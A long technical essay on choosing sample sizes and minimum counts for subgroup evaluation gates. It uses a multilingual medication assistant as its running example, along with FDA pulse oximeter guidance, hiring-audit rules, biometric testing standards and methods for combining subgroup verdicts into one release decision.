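This is the one-sided formula in NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a handbook page on testing defect rates. For an assistant that truly fails 6.7% of Bengali questions, it becomes

[ ( 1.645 × 0.300 + 0.842 × 0.249 ) / 0.0333 ]² ≈ 445

The handbook also gives a correction that adds 1/(*p*₀ − *p*₁), which raises the minimum sample size to about 475. The developer's test, with 90 questions, had a 28% chance of passing such an assistant, so the likely result was "insufficient evidence".

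The distance between the true rate and the threshold matters most, because the formula divides by its square:

| True failure rate | Cases for 80% power to pass at a 10% threshold |
|---|---|
| 2% | 61 |
| 4% | about 120 |
| 5% | 179 |
| 6.7% | about 445 |
| 8% | about 1,300 |
| 10% or more | no number is enough |

The developer therefore has to choose a true rate to plan for. The observed 6.7% is a poor choice because it came from only 90 questions, too few to estimate the true rate precisely. If the true rate is 4%, planning for 6.7% wastes more than 300 graded answers. If it is 8%, the 445 cases are far too few. If it is above 10%, the developer would be running a larger test on an assistant that ought to fail.

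It is better to plan for the performance that the developer wants to be able to recognise, which here was a 5% failure rate. With 179 cases, an assistant at that target would have an 81% chance of passing. If the Bengali assistant is worse than the target, an undecided result is more likely, which seems fair. Raising the power from 80% to 90% takes about 240 cases. Whether the extra cases are worth the money depends on what happens to Bengali speakers when a good assistant does not pass.

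Industrial inspectors choose sampling plans in much the same way. In one of NIST's two methods, the inspector picks two points on the curve that relates true quality to the chance of acceptance, one for the consumer's risk and one for the producer's, then solves for the plan. If the chance of passing must be at most 5% when the true failure rate is 10%, and at least 80% when the true failure rate is 5%, the solution is to test 179 cases and allow at most 11 failures.

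These figures assume independent cases. If the Bengali questions came in threes from the same leaflets, as in the earlier example, the required number would rise from 179 to about 300. The chance that all six languages pass is also lower than the chance that a given one does.

### Gap and loss limits

Comparisons need more cases than absolute limits because both sides have sampling error. Suppose Bengali and English truly fail at the same rate *p*, and the developer wants an 80% chance of showing that Bengali is less than a margin *M* worse. With equal numbers of questions in both languages, each needs

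*n* = ( 1.645 + 0.842 )² × 2*p*(1 − *p*) / *M*²

At a true rate of 5% and a margin of 5 points, the minimum is 235 questions in each language. If English already has 1,200, Bengali needs about 130. Bengali would still need about 120 even with an unlimited number of English questions, so the developer cannot make up for missing Bengali questions by adding English ones.

A loss limit has a smaller margin but can use the same questions for both versions. The number of cases then depends on the share of answers that flip between right and wrong. If the versions are equally good and 4% of answers flip, as in the Llama comparison, a 2-point margin takes

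( 1.645 + 0.842 )² × 0.04 / 0.02² ≈ 620 questions

If each version answered a separate set of questions and failed 5% of the time, each set would need about 1,470 questions. Pairing reduces this to 620, which is still far more than the developer has in Bengali.

### The smallest breach a test can detect

A team can also turn the calculation round and ask how bad an assistant must be before a test of a given size is likely to expose it. The medication gate has these limits:

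| Cases | Most failures for a pass | Fewest failures for a fail | Passes 80% of the time at a true rate of about | Fails 80% of the time at a true rate of about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | none possible | 4 | none | 41% |
| 40 | 0 | 8 | 0.6% | 25% |
| 90 | 4 | 15 | 3.5% | 20% |
| 300 | 21 | 40 | 6% | 15% |
| 1,200 | 102 | 138 | 8% | 12% |

With 40 Yoruba questions, an assistant has a good chance of passing only if it is nearly perfect, and a good chance of failing only if it gets at least a quarter of the questions wrong. For assistants in between, the result will usually be undecided.

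In *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Ferrara (2026) uses the term "resolution limit" for the smallest disparity that a fairness audit can detect in a group of a given size. Ferrara and colleagues had calculated this limit for their test of whether a system refuses one group more often than everyone else. When the system refuses 30% of people overall, the test flags a group of 10 only if the system refuses at least 6 of them. When the overall rate is 50%, the threshold rises to 9.

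If the system refuses 90% of people overall, the test can flag a higher refusal rate only in a group of at least 35, and in a group of exactly 35 the system must refuse everyone. A lender with that overall rate could turn down all 34 applicants from one group without a flag. Under the method's flat prior, and treating the overall rate as known, the probability that the group's true refusal rate is no higher than 90% after *n* refusals out of *n* is 0.9ⁿ⁺¹. The two-sided 5% test requires this to be below 2.5%, which first happens at *n* = 35. The arithmetic is nearly the same as for the 29-case plan, since in both cases even the most extreme result is too likely to occur by chance in a smaller group.

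The resolution limit therefore depends on the direction of the harm. Where refusals are common, extra refusals are hard to notice. The medication gate, by contrast, can establish a fail with far fewer questions than a pass. Two failures in two questions would be enough for a fail, since an assistant at the 10% threshold would produce that only 1% of the time, but a pass takes at least 29 questions.

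A later method, described in *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026), scores each group by how far its interval lies from zero. An interval from 4 to 16 points scores 4 points, and one that includes zero scores zero. This avoids penalising a model for noise, which is useful during training. It has a serious weakness as a release measure, because a group too small to reveal a disparity gets the same zero as a group without one. Since the overall score is an average across groups, splitting the data into more tiny groups can lower it without improving anyone's treatment. Anyone who reports such an average should list the groups that were too small to reveal a disparity.

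### When only some cases count

Only positives count toward sensitivity, also called the true-positive rate. Whittle and colleagues convert the number of positives needed into total cases by dividing by the prevalence, the share of cases that are positive:

total cases = positives needed / prevalence

Estimating a sensitivity of 90% with a confidence interval 10 points wide requires 139 patients who have the disease. If one patient in ten has the disease, each subgroup needs almost 1,400 patients.

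The same conversion applies to missed warnings of dangerous drug interactions, which come up in one medication question in ten. If the developer wants to show that the assistant misses fewer than 10% of these warnings, the smallest plan has 29 interaction questions, or about 290 Bengali questions in total. A random draw of 290 questions contains 29 about interactions on average, but it will contain fewer nearly half the time. A 95% chance of getting at least 29 takes about 380 questions, so it is far less work to write 29 interaction questions on purpose.

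A reasonably large group can still contain few positives. In Zhang and Chu's audit of hospital readmissions, every group had at least 100 records, but one comparison of true-positive rates by race used 43 readmissions in one group and 31 in the other. Some patients appeared more than once, so these readmissions came from 38 and 24 patients. The audit's limit for the gap between the two rates was 5 percentage points. If both rates were near 50%, the estimated gap would be uncertain by about 23 points in either direction, even with every record treated as independent.

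### How far real and synthetic audits fall short

Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, tested an audit procedure on synthetic patients with 16 diseases. They divided the patients into 78 subgroups by attributes such as race, income and insurance, and estimated that detecting a 0.05 gap in error rates would take roughly 8,000 patients per group. All 78 subgroups were smaller than that, with a median of 308 patients. The smallest, Black patients without insurance, had 30.

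The true requirement is somewhat higher. Roy and colleagues' simulations show 73% power at 8,000 patients and 88% at 12,000, so 80% takes about 9,500. The number is so large because the audit compares true-positive rates. At the rate of 30% that they use as a reference, a two-sided 5% test needs

( 1.96 + 0.84 )² × 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 / 0.05² ≈ 1,320 positives per group

Their power figures fit this formula if about one patient in seven is a positive, which turns 1,320 positives into well over 9,000 patients.

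The smallest detectable gaps listed for each sample size conflict with the power figures beside them. At 1,000 patients, the listed gap is 0.046, but the power to detect a gap of 0.05 is only 15%. The listed gaps make sense only if every patient counts as a positive. With one positive in seven patients, the detectable gap at 1,000 patients would be about 0.15. A team that relied on the listed gap would expect its audit to detect much smaller gaps than it could.

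For the individual attributes, Roy and colleagues count only positives. The smallest age group had about 30, enough to detect a gap of 0.33. The observed gap of 0.11 was not significant for any disease, but an audit this small would probably have missed a gap twice that size. When they combined race with insurance, the smallest group had about three positives. For that group, the formula gives a detectable gap of 1.02, which is larger than any possible gap.

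By luck, an audit sometimes finds a gap smaller than these detectable gaps. The audit found a significant gap by race in 11 of the 16 diseases, although the average gap of 0.27 was less than half the detectable gap.

Adu Bonsu's intensive care audit used real records, with about 50,000 patients in the test set. The power calculation concerned differences in AUC between the two models, and it was possible for 156 subgroups. Only 57 of them, or 36.5%, had adequate power:

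| Subgroups defined by | Share with adequate power |
|---|---|
| One attribute | 75.0% |
| Two attributes | 31.3% |
| Three attributes | 0.0% |

Even a large hospital dataset did not have enough data to evaluate any three-way subgroup. Having more patients did not always make a subgroup sufficient. The 3,386 heart patients were enough, but 4,106 patients under 40 with no other recorded illnesses were not. This is probably because few young, otherwise healthy patients die, and AUC depends on both deaths and survivors.

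Adu Bonsu's simulations also show that standard power formulas can be unreliable for very small groups. With 25 patients and no true difference between the models, the test reported a difference 60.6% of the time, while the approximation predicted 29.2%. A test that so often reports differences that do not exist is not useful, even if it also detects most real ones. The simulated and predicted rates were closer from about 200 patients upwards.

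### Dividing a fixed budget between groups

If the budget stays at 1,792 graded answers, the easiest way to help small languages is to divide it differently.

Proportional sampling draws test cases from each language in proportion to its real use. It suits an overall estimate, and *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (2024) recommends it for this. A refinement called Neyman allocation assigns more cases to groups whose results vary more. It can improve the overall estimate, but may make it much worse if it relies on poor advance predictions of performance. Neither method is designed to give every group enough cases to be judged separately.

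*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) draws half of every audit sample from each of two groups, whatever their shares of the population. This is close to ideal for comparing the groups' failure rates. With 600 questions and a true failure rate of 5% in both languages, an equal split between English and Quechua gives a standard error of 1.8 percentage points for the gap in failure rates. A split in the original ratio of 100 to 1 would leave only six Quechua questions and raise the standard error to 8.9 points.

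A compromise guarantees a minimum for each group and divides the rest in proportion. *Say One Thing, Do Another?* (2025), an evaluation of AI agents that operate mobile phones, sampled its test steps this way and then gave every model the same ones, so that the results were paired. With a minimum of 179 per language, the medication budget would look like this:

| Language | By share of use | Equal | Minimum of 179, rest by share |
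|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1,200 | 299 | 660 |
| Spanish | 300 | 299 | 299 |
| Polish | 150 | 299 | 239 |
| Bengali | 90 | 299 | 215 |
| Yoruba | 40 | 298 | 195 |
| Quechua | 12 | 298 | 184 |

The compromise would give every language a reasonable chance of passing if the assistant met the 5% target. The overall estimate would be only slightly less precise. If the true failure rate were 6% everywhere, its standard error would rise from 0.6 to 0.7 points under the compromise, compared with 1.0 under equal sampling. When calculating the overall rate, the developer must weight each language by its share of use, because otherwise the small languages would count too much.

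The total number of answers stays the same, but the developer would need pharmacists to grade 184 answers in Quechua instead of 12, and somebody would have to write the 172 extra questions.

### A written justification

A sample size is easy to defend if a reader can see which assumption produced it and what the test cannot show. The developer might write this for Bengali:

> The true failure rate in Bengali must be below 10%, shown with a one-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson bound, and the target is 5%. The test has 179 questions, each based on a different medicine leaflet. Bengali passes with 11 failures or fewer and fails with 26 or more, while 12 to 25 failures count as insufficient evidence. An assistant that truly fails 10% of questions would pass 4.9% of the time, and one that meets the 5% target would pass 81% of the time. One that truly fails 20% would get a fail about 98% of the time.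 In the last test, the assistant failed 6.7% of questions. If that is its true rate, it has a 47% chance of passing this one, and raising the chance to 80% would take about 445 questions. We chose not to pay for the extra questions because our priority is to recognise an assistant that meets the target. About 18 questions will concern dangerous drug interactions. Even if the assistant answers all 18 correctly, the upper bound on its failure rate for them will be 15.3%, so this test cannot show that it gives those warnings reliably. The clinical safety lead approved this plan before anyone ran the assistant on these questions.

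## Minimum counts used by regulators, standards and software, and their reasons

A calculated sample size applies to one test with a specific threshold and target. Regulators, standards bodies and software developers often publish a single minimum for everyone instead, such as 30 cases per group. Some of these minimums determine when an agency may publish a figure, others how many people a manufacturer should test, and a few how much data a group needs before it can pass. A minimum that suits one purpose may not suit another. For example, twelve Quechua questions are enough to publish "12 of 12 correct" but too few for a pass at a 10% threshold.

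### Pulse oximeters: from 10 participants to 150

A pulse oximeter is a sensor, usually clipped to a finger, that shines light through the skin to estimate how much oxygen the blood carries. Melanin absorbs some of that light. If the device reads too high on dark skin, a nurse may not notice that a patient is short of oxygen.

Manufacturers test oximeters on healthy volunteers while a laboratory lowers their blood oxygen. The laboratory compares each reading with a blood sample taken at the same moment. The average error is called the bias. The root-mean-square error reflects both the bias and how widely the readings scatter.

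In 2013, the FDA recommended at least 10 participants, including two with dark skin (or 15% of the total, if that was more). If a device misread badly on one dark-skinned person in four, a test with two dark-skinned participants would include nobody affected, and so miss the problem, 56% of the time (0.75²).

The FDA's *Performance Evaluation of Pulse Oximeters* (2024), a briefing for its advisory panel, proposed 24 participants. Eleven months later, the FDA's *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), a draft guidance, raised the number to 150:

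| | 2013 guidance | 2024 proposal | 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 10 | 24 | 150 |
| Paired readings | 200 | 480 | 3,000 |
| Participants with dark skin | 2 or 15%, whichever is larger | 25% (6 people) | 25% (38 people) |
| Limits on differences in bias between skin tones | None | Apply to the estimate | Apply to the 95% interval |

The two later versions use the ten-shade Monk Skin Tone scale, divided into three groups (1–4, 5–7 and 8–10). At least a quarter of the participants must be in each group.

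Both versions set the same limits on the difference in bias between any two skin-tone groups. The difference must be below 3.5 percentage points when true oxygen saturation is 70–85%, and below 1.5 points when saturation is above 85%. A second analysis applies the same limits to skin color measured by an instrument at the sensor.

The 2024 proposal applied these limits to the estimated difference, so a device with a measured difference of 1.4 points would have met the 1.5-point limit even if its interval extended to 3 points. Under the 2025 draft, the whole interval must lie within the limits, so the manufacturer has to show that the difference is small. The draft also requires the upper 95% limit of the overall root-mean-square error to be below 3%.

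The 3,000 readings provide far less information than 3,000 independent ones would because each person supplies about 20. If differences between people accounted for half of the variation in errors, 20 readings from one person would be about as informative as two independent readings. The number of people in each group therefore matters much more than the number of readings.

### Why 150?

The advisory panel discussed the 24-participant plan in February 2024. According to Healio (2024), the panel accepted 24 as an improvement on 10 in its summing-up and cited an "80% power number". But the statistician Ben Saville thought members wanted a formal test for differences by skin tone, which might justify a larger sample.

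The 2025 draft added the formal test and again gave 80% power as the reason for its sample size. The FDA advises manufacturers to calculate the sample each criterion needs and use the largest. It then recommends 150 or more, without showing a calculation or stating the true difference it assumed. It also says the right number depends on the device's accuracy and the variability of its readings, both of which differ between devices.

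Al-Faruque (2025, *Stakeholders*) reported that two trade groups, the Medical Device Manufacturers Association and AdvaMed, objected to the number 150 as arbitrary. The Medical Device Manufacturers Association said the number came from data on one borderline device and lacked a detailed statistical justification. Both groups warned that testing laboratories might not have the capacity for such large studies, which could cause shortages, especially of devices for newborns.

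The complaint about the missing justification is fair. But it does not follow that a smaller sample would be enough. Suppose each person's average error varies around the group average with a standard deviation *s*, and the true difference in bias between two groups is *d*. For an 80% chance of showing that the difference is below 1.5 points, each group needs about

2*s*² × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (1.5 − *d*)²

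participants. With three equal groups, the total is:

| Standard deviation between people | True difference of 0.5 points | True difference of 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 48 | 189 |
| 1.5 points | 108 | 426 |
| 2 points | 189 | 753 |

The standard deviations are invented, and the formula covers only one of the comparisons a device must pass. Even so, 150 participants would be more than enough for a consistent device with little bias but far too few for a borderline one.

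The formula also shows why the 2025 criteria would not work with 24 participants. The 2024 briefing suggested groups of 6, 9 and 9. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the standard error of the difference between the first two groups would be 1.5 × √(1/6 + 1/9), or 0.79 points. The 95% interval would extend 1.55 points either side of the estimate, so even a device with a measured difference of zero would fail.

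Lipnick, Ehie and colleagues argue for a flexible number of participants in a journal article reprinted as Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines*. They report broad agreement that 10 participants were too few, but no agreement on the right number, because each oximeter model needs a different one. They also note that the limits on bias rest largely on preliminary data from one or two oximeters. They suggest an adaptive study, which can stop with fewer than 150 participants when the results justify it. The FDA draft already mentions this option but gives no minimum for it.

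An observer assigns people to the three skin-tone groups by eye, and the draft requires only half of the darkest group to have dark skin as measured by an instrument. Lipnick and colleagues point out that this could be as little as 12.5% of the participants, or 19 people out of 150. A large study could therefore still include few people from the group that prompted the rule.

The guidance was still a draft in October 2026. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that finalizing it is a second-tier priority for the FDA in fiscal 2027, which means the agency will publish it if resources permit. Until the draft is final, the 2013 guidance remains in place, with its minimum of 10 participants.

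Public documents contain little evidence of even that low minimum. Sleep Review describes a study of the summaries that the FDA publishes when it clears an oximeter, which found that only 25% of summaries since 2016 contained any of 17 terms related to race, ethnicity or skin color. But the summaries omit much of what manufacturers submit, and the FDA found that submissions included more data on skin pigmentation after 2013.

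### Thirty-four oximeters, 24 people at a time

Hughes, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Pulse oximeter performance and skin pigment*, tested 34 oximeters under current and expected rules. They planned for groups of at least 24 people, a quarter of them with dark skin, based on what the FDA and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) had shared at the time. The results for groups of 24 were:

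| Criteria | Oximeters that passed, out of 34 |
|---|---|
| ISO standard of 2017 | 28 |
| FDA guidance of 2013 | 22 |
| Anticipated ISO standard | 21 |
| Anticipated FDA guidance | 1 |

Some of the 33 devices that missed the criteria might pass the FDA's proposed test, which calls for 150 participants. Intervals from 24 people are wide, and more devices passed when the groups were larger. A device may have missed the criteria because it was biased or because the test had too few participants to show that it met them. Eleven of the 34 devices read higher on dark skin than on light skin.

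Hughes and colleagues also simulated the effect of choosing different participants. Eighteen oximeters, more than half of the devices, could pass or fail depending on who was in the group, even when the test met the expected minimum.

Manufacturers can run their own tests, so one could get a borderline device to pass by testing several groups of 24 and submitting the best result. The FDA draft recommends enrolling participants consecutively and analyzing everyone enrolled. These safeguards against selection would matter even if the minimum stayed at 24.

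Researchers sometimes justify their sample size by citing a regulator's minimum. *Laser-based pulse oximetry eliminates pigmentation effects on oxygen saturation measurements*, a pilot study, took its sample size from the FDA and ISO documents. The 2025 ISO draft requires at least 24 participants, with six in the three darkest categories and six in the three lightest. The study used nine from each group. If the standard deviation between people were 1.5 points, two groups of nine would give an interval of about 1.4 points on either side of the measured difference, which is weak support for the title's claim that the method eliminates pigmentation effects.

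*Accuracy and Bias of Pulse Oximetry in the Intensive Care Unit* reports uncertain results more carefully. Its estimates of the effect of skin tone on three oximeters were too imprecise to show bias, and its conclusion states that a small effect cannot be entirely excluded.

### Hiring audits

US hiring rules take the opposite approach to small groups, because the burden of proof is on whoever alleges discrimination. The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978, contain the four-fifths rule. Agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact, or disadvantage caused by the hiring procedure, if it is less than 80% of the rate for the group with the highest rate.

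This rule has a small-numbers clause, under which a larger gap may not count if it is based on small numbers and is not statistically significant. The clause sets no minimum count. The agencies' official questions and answers give the example of an employer that hires 16 of 80 white applicants (20%) and 3 of 20 Black applicants (15%). The ratio of the rates is 75%, but if the employer had hired one more Black applicant and one fewer white applicant, the Black rate would have been higher.

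The reasoning is sound, but it also protects employers with much larger gaps. Suppose the employer had hired only one of the 20 Black applicants, a quarter of the white rate. If every applicant had the same chance, a result at least that bad for the Black applicants would occur about 10% of the time, so it would not be significant at the 5% level. The result would be significant only if the employer had hired none of them, which would happen 2% of the time by chance.

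If the figures suggest adverse impact but are too small to be reliable, the guidelines allow agencies to consider results from a longer period or from similar use of the same procedure elsewhere. Federal enforcement has weakened. An executive order of April 2025 required agencies to give low priority to cases based on unequal outcomes alone, but it did not repeal the federal statute that allows applicants to bring such cases themselves.

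New York City's Local Law 144 applies to software that substantially assists hiring or promotion decisions. Employers who use it must publish a yearly independent audit that compares selection rates by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023. The city's rules let the auditor leave a category out of the ratio calculations if it makes up less than 2% of the data.

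A group's percentage share is a poor measure of how much evidence there is about it. An auditor could leave out a group of 4,900 among 250,000 applicants, although it is large enough for a precise comparison, but would have to keep a group of 10 among 500. In the medication test, the auditor could exclude Quechua, at 0.7% of the cases, but not Yoruba, at 2.2%, although the Yoruba result is also inconclusive.

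The exclusion does less harm here than it would in a release gate. The published summary must justify it and still report the excluded group's size and selection rate. The law also requires employers to publish the ratios but sets no minimum ratio, so leaving out a group cannot change a failing result to a passing one.

### Biometric tests: the rules of 3 and 30

Testers of fingerprint and face recognition systems use two rules with explicit derivations, both in the international standard ISO/IEC 19795-1. One is the rule of three, which sets an upper bound of 3/*n* on the error rate when a test has no errors.

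The other is the rule of 30, proposed by the speech researcher George Doddington. It says that after at least 30 errors, a tester can be 90% confident that the true error rate is within 30% of the observed one. The number comes from the standard error. When errors are rare, the standard error of a count of *k* errors is about √*k*, so relative to the count it is 1/√*k*. A 90% interval extends 1.645 standard errors each way:

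1.645 / √30 = 0.30

For example, 30 errors in 3,000 trials give a rate of 1%, with an interval from 0.7% to 1.3%.

The rule of 30 sets a minimum number of errors rather than cases, so the number of trials needed rises as errors become rarer. Collecting 30 failures takes about 600 medication questions at a failure rate of 5% and about 3,000 at 1%.

But the rule sets the minimum number of failures for estimating a rate, and a gate decision often needs fewer. Polish had only 27 failures, yet its lower bound of 13.0% is already well above the threshold. A language with 179 questions can pass with 11 failures. If a developer required 30 failures before giving a verdict, good systems would need the longest tests because they fail least often.

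ISO/IEC 19795-10, published in 2024, covers differences in biometric performance between demographic groups. Applying the rule of 30 to each group can take a very large number of trials. If a system wrongly matches two different people once in 10,000 comparisons, each group needs 300,000 comparisons to produce 30 errors. Comparing everyone in a group of 300 with everyone else in it yields 44,850 pairs, but each person appears in 299 of them. The rule of 30 assumes independent trials, so these pairs provide much less information than the same number of independent comparisons would.

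### US health statistics: a count plus a width

The National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS), which runs many of the main US health surveys, has published standards for deciding when a percentage is reliable enough to print. Its 2017 standards for proportions combine a minimum count with a check on the 95% confidence interval:

- The group must have at least 30 respondents, and an effective sample size of at least 30 after allowing for clustering.
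- If the interval is 30 percentage points wide or more, NCHS withholds the figure.
- If it is 5 points wide or less, NCHS publishes the figure.
- In between, NCHS publishes the figure only if the interval's width is at most 130% of the estimate.

Statisticians also review a result with no events before publication. The medication results, treated as a simple random sample, would come out as follows:

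| Language | Failures | Interval width | Width relative to the rate | Publish? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 60 of 1,200 | 3 points | 51% | Yes |
| Spanish | 18 of 300 | 6 points | 95% | Yes |
| Polish | 27 of 150 | 13 points | 71% | Yes |
| Bengali | 6 of 90 | 11 points | 172% | No |
| Yoruba | 1 of 40 | 13 points | 524% | No |
| Quechua | 0 of 12 | 26 points | Undefined | No |

The Bengali and Yoruba figures would have passed a rule that required only a minimum count of 30. They fail the width check because their intervals are wide relative to their low observed rates.

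The three languages whose rates NCHS would withhold are also the three with insufficient evidence in the gate, but the two rules can give different results. A language with 9 failures in 179 questions would pass the gate, but NCHS would withhold its rate because the interval, from 2.3% to 9.3%, is 139% as wide as the rate. A language with 30 failures in 300 questions would have a publishable rate of 10%, but too little evidence to show whether it met the gate's threshold.

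### Floors in evaluation software

Software for AI evaluation tends to use a count alone as its minimum. NVIDIA's gate returns "insufficient evidence" for benchmarks with fewer than 10 paired questions, and RISED excludes groups with fewer than 30 patients from its subgroup verdict. The evalstats package reports no statistics for fewer than 15 cases.

Arawjo explains that the package needed a point below which it would make no guarantees, and that simulations "loosely informed" the choice of 15. At around 15 cases, it became hardest to limit false alarms without losing the ability to detect real differences. Other research had also found that corrections for a language-model judge work poorly with very few human labels. These are reasonable grounds for a limit on where the software's methods work, but they don't establish whether 15 cases are enough to justify releasing a system.

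At the developer's 10% threshold, four common floors would have these consequences:

| Cases | Upper bound after a perfect score | A system that truly fails 5% passes the interval rule | A system that truly fails 20% has an observed rate of 10% or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | Never | 38% |
| 15 | 18.1% | Never | 17% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 21% | 12% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 44% | 0.6% |

The last column matters for a gate that uses only the observed rate once a group has enough cases. With a minimum of 10 cases, such a gate would pass a system with twice the permitted failure rate more than a third of the time. An interval rule avoids this problem even with a minimum of 10 or 15, because no group that small can pass it.

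Introductory statistics courses often teach that averages start to follow a bell curve at a sample size of 30. This rule works poorly for rare failures. If a system fails 2% of the time, 55% of tests with 30 cases will contain no failures.

A minimum count of 100 is much better at this threshold, but it can still fail when the metric uses only some of the cases, as with the 31 readmissions in Zhang and Chu's hospital audit.

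### Can a bare count be defended?

By the rule of three, a perfect score on 30 cases can support a claim that the failure rate is below about 10%, and a perfect score on 100 cases can support a claim that it is below about 3%. A team that requires 30 cases per group has therefore implicitly chosen a threshold near 10%. If the team actually needs a threshold of 1%, even 100 perfect answers are far too few, whereas nine would be enough for a threshold of 30%.

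| Rule | Minimum | Purpose | Groups below the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA draft, 2025 | 150 participants, 25% in each skin-tone group | Testing | The manufacturer may propose another approach |
| New York City | 2% of the data | Publishing a ratio | The auditor may omit the ratio but must report the numbers |
| Rule of 30 | 30 errors | Estimating an error rate | The estimate is less precise |
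| NCHS | 30 respondents and a narrow enough interval | Publishing a percentage | The agency withholds the figure |
| NVIDIA | 10 paired questions | Giving a verdict | Insufficient evidence |
| evalstats | 15 cases | Reporting statistics | The package reports none |
| RISED | 30 patients | Counting toward the verdict | The software reports the group but does not count it |

A minimum count alone is not a defensible condition for passing, because it ignores the threshold, the results and any clustering. The upper bound accounts for the threshold and the results, and also for clustering if the developer uses the effective number of cases. A team that checks the bound does not need a separate minimum count.

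A minimum count has other uses. It can set the sample size below which a formula is too unreliable to use, and an agency may withhold counts below a minimum because a reader could identify the people behind them. It is also a convenient way to record a plan, as long as the plan also states the threshold, target and power behind it. The FDA's 150 would be much easier to judge if the draft gave the assumed true difference as well as the limits and the 80% power.

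The greatest danger of a minimum count is that a product may be released for groups the gate ignored. Suppose the medication developer's gate ignores languages with fewer than 100 cases, which excludes Bengali, Yoruba and Quechua. Once the developer fixes the Polish answers, every language the gate counted passes, and the assistant goes live in all six languages, including those three.

Suppose the assistant's true failure rate on Yoruba questions is 20%. Under the interval rule, it would pass a 40-question test only if it answered every question correctly, which would happen about once in 7,500 tests. Under the gate that ignores small groups, the Yoruba results could not stop the release, even if all 40 answers were wrong.

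Such a gate also rewards a developer for keeping groups small. The Polish group, tested on 150 questions, failed. If the developer had stopped at 99 questions, or had split the group by sex into two groups of 75, the worst result in the test would not have counted toward the decision.

A minimum count should therefore only prevent a group from passing. A group below the minimum should still fail if it has enough failures, and should otherwise be recorded as having insufficient evidence.

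## Combining subgroup verdicts into one release decision

The medication assistant has two passes, one fail and three results of insufficient evidence, and the developer must turn them into one decision. Many statisticians would first correct for multiple testing by making each test stricter, because six tests give six chances of an error. Whether the gate needs that correction depends on what the developer claims by releasing the assistant.

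### When every language must pass

Suppose the developer releases the assistant only if all six languages pass. Each test can then stay at 5%, and the chance of releasing an assistant that breaches the threshold in any language is still at most 5%. The proof is short:

1. Suppose the assistant breaches the threshold in at least one language, such as Yoruba.
2. A release requires every language to pass, including Yoruba, so a release is no more likely than a Yoruba pass.
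3. The Yoruba test passes a breaching assistant at most 5% of the time.

The proof works for any number of languages, whether or not their results are independent. Statisticians call this an intersection-union test. *Familial inference* (2022), a paper on statistical tests, credits the result to Roger Berger in 1982 and says such tests are usually conservative. If all six languages were exactly at the threshold, a release would require six false passes, which has a chance of about 1 in 64 million if the results are independent. The risk approaches 5% only when one language breaches the threshold and the others are almost certain to pass.

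For the same reason, both halves of an equivalence test can use the full 5% significance level, as *On the Confidence Intervals in Bioequivalence Studies* (2023) shows for comparisons of generic drugs with the originals.

Requiring every subgroup to pass reduces the power to approve a good assistant. An assistant that truly fails 2% of questions passes a 61-case test 88% of the time. If results are independent across six languages, it passes all six tests only 46% of the time (0.88⁶). With sixty groups, it would pass them all in about one of every 2,000 evaluations. If the results are dependent, the six-language figure can be anywhere from 28% to 88%.

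Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, propose correcting the power instead of the significance level. To give a good system an 80% chance of passing all *M* tests, they allow each test a 20%/*M* chance of wrongly failing it. With six languages, each test needs 96.7% power. At the 5% target failure rate, that takes about 330 questions per language instead of 179. The total of about 2,000 questions is not much more than the 1,792 answers the developer already grades, but far more of them would be in Yoruba and Quechua.

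### Spotify's rule for guardrails

Schultzberg and colleagues developed this correction for Spotify's A/B tests, which compare users who randomly receive a change to the app with users who do not. Spotify's rule recommends releasing a change only if:

- at least one success metric, such as minutes of music played, improves significantly
- every guardrail metric is shown to be no worse than its margin allows
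- no metric deteriorates significantly
- no check of the experiment itself fails, such as a check that the two groups have the planned sizes.

Each additional success metric adds another chance of a false improvement, so Spotify divides the 5% false-positive rate by the number of success metrics. Every guardrail must pass, so each is tested at the full 5%, and the number of guardrails affects only the power calculation. Spotify's *Risk-Aware Product Decisions in A/B Tests with Multiple Metrics*, a summary for engineers, points out that standard corrections assume a company releases a change if any metric moves.

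The rule was meant to release a real improvement at least 80% of the time. In simulations with ten independent metrics (five success metrics and five guardrails), it did so 26% of the time with no corrections, 32% with corrected significance levels alone, and 86% when the experiment was also large enough for the power correction. When the change had no effect, the fully corrected rule released it in at most 4.5% of trials, while the uncorrected rule released it in up to 11.3%.

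*Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner* (Schultzberg, 2026) defends the simplest correction, Bonferroni, which divides the 5% equally. With two success metrics and ten guardrails, each success metric is tested at 0.025, whereas dividing by all twelve metrics would lower that to 0.004. In an analysis that included 1,296 Spotify experiments, more powerful corrections raised the share of changes released by only 4 to 5 percentage points. Spotify keeps Bonferroni because it gives every metric a simple interval. For the decision to abort an experiment, Schultzberg corrects for all the metrics, because any of them can trigger it.

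The intersection-union proof justifies leaving guardrails uncorrected better than one of Schultzberg's informal arguments does. The proof shows that an update that improves English answers but ruins Yoruba ones has at most a 5% chance of being released. The informal argument would count releasing that update as correct, because it counts any release as correct if a success metric truly improves, even if a guardrail passed by mistake.

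Spotify's *Beyond Winning* also describes an all-metrics standard, under which a neutral result counts as informative only if every metric had enough power. Only about 64% of experiments gave a usable answer, even though Spotify has 696 million users.

Spotify also offers a weaker guardrail, described in *Better Product Decisions with Guardrail Metrics*, that blocks a release only after significant deterioration and does not increase the required sample size. This is "release unless shown harmful", and it would give little protection to a language with 40 questions.

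### When languages launch separately

The developer might instead launch each language as soon as it passes. Any of the six tests could then wrongly pass a language that breaches the threshold. If all six languages were exactly at the threshold and each test independently had the full 5% chance of a false pass, the chance of at least one false pass would be 1 − 0.95⁶, or 26%.

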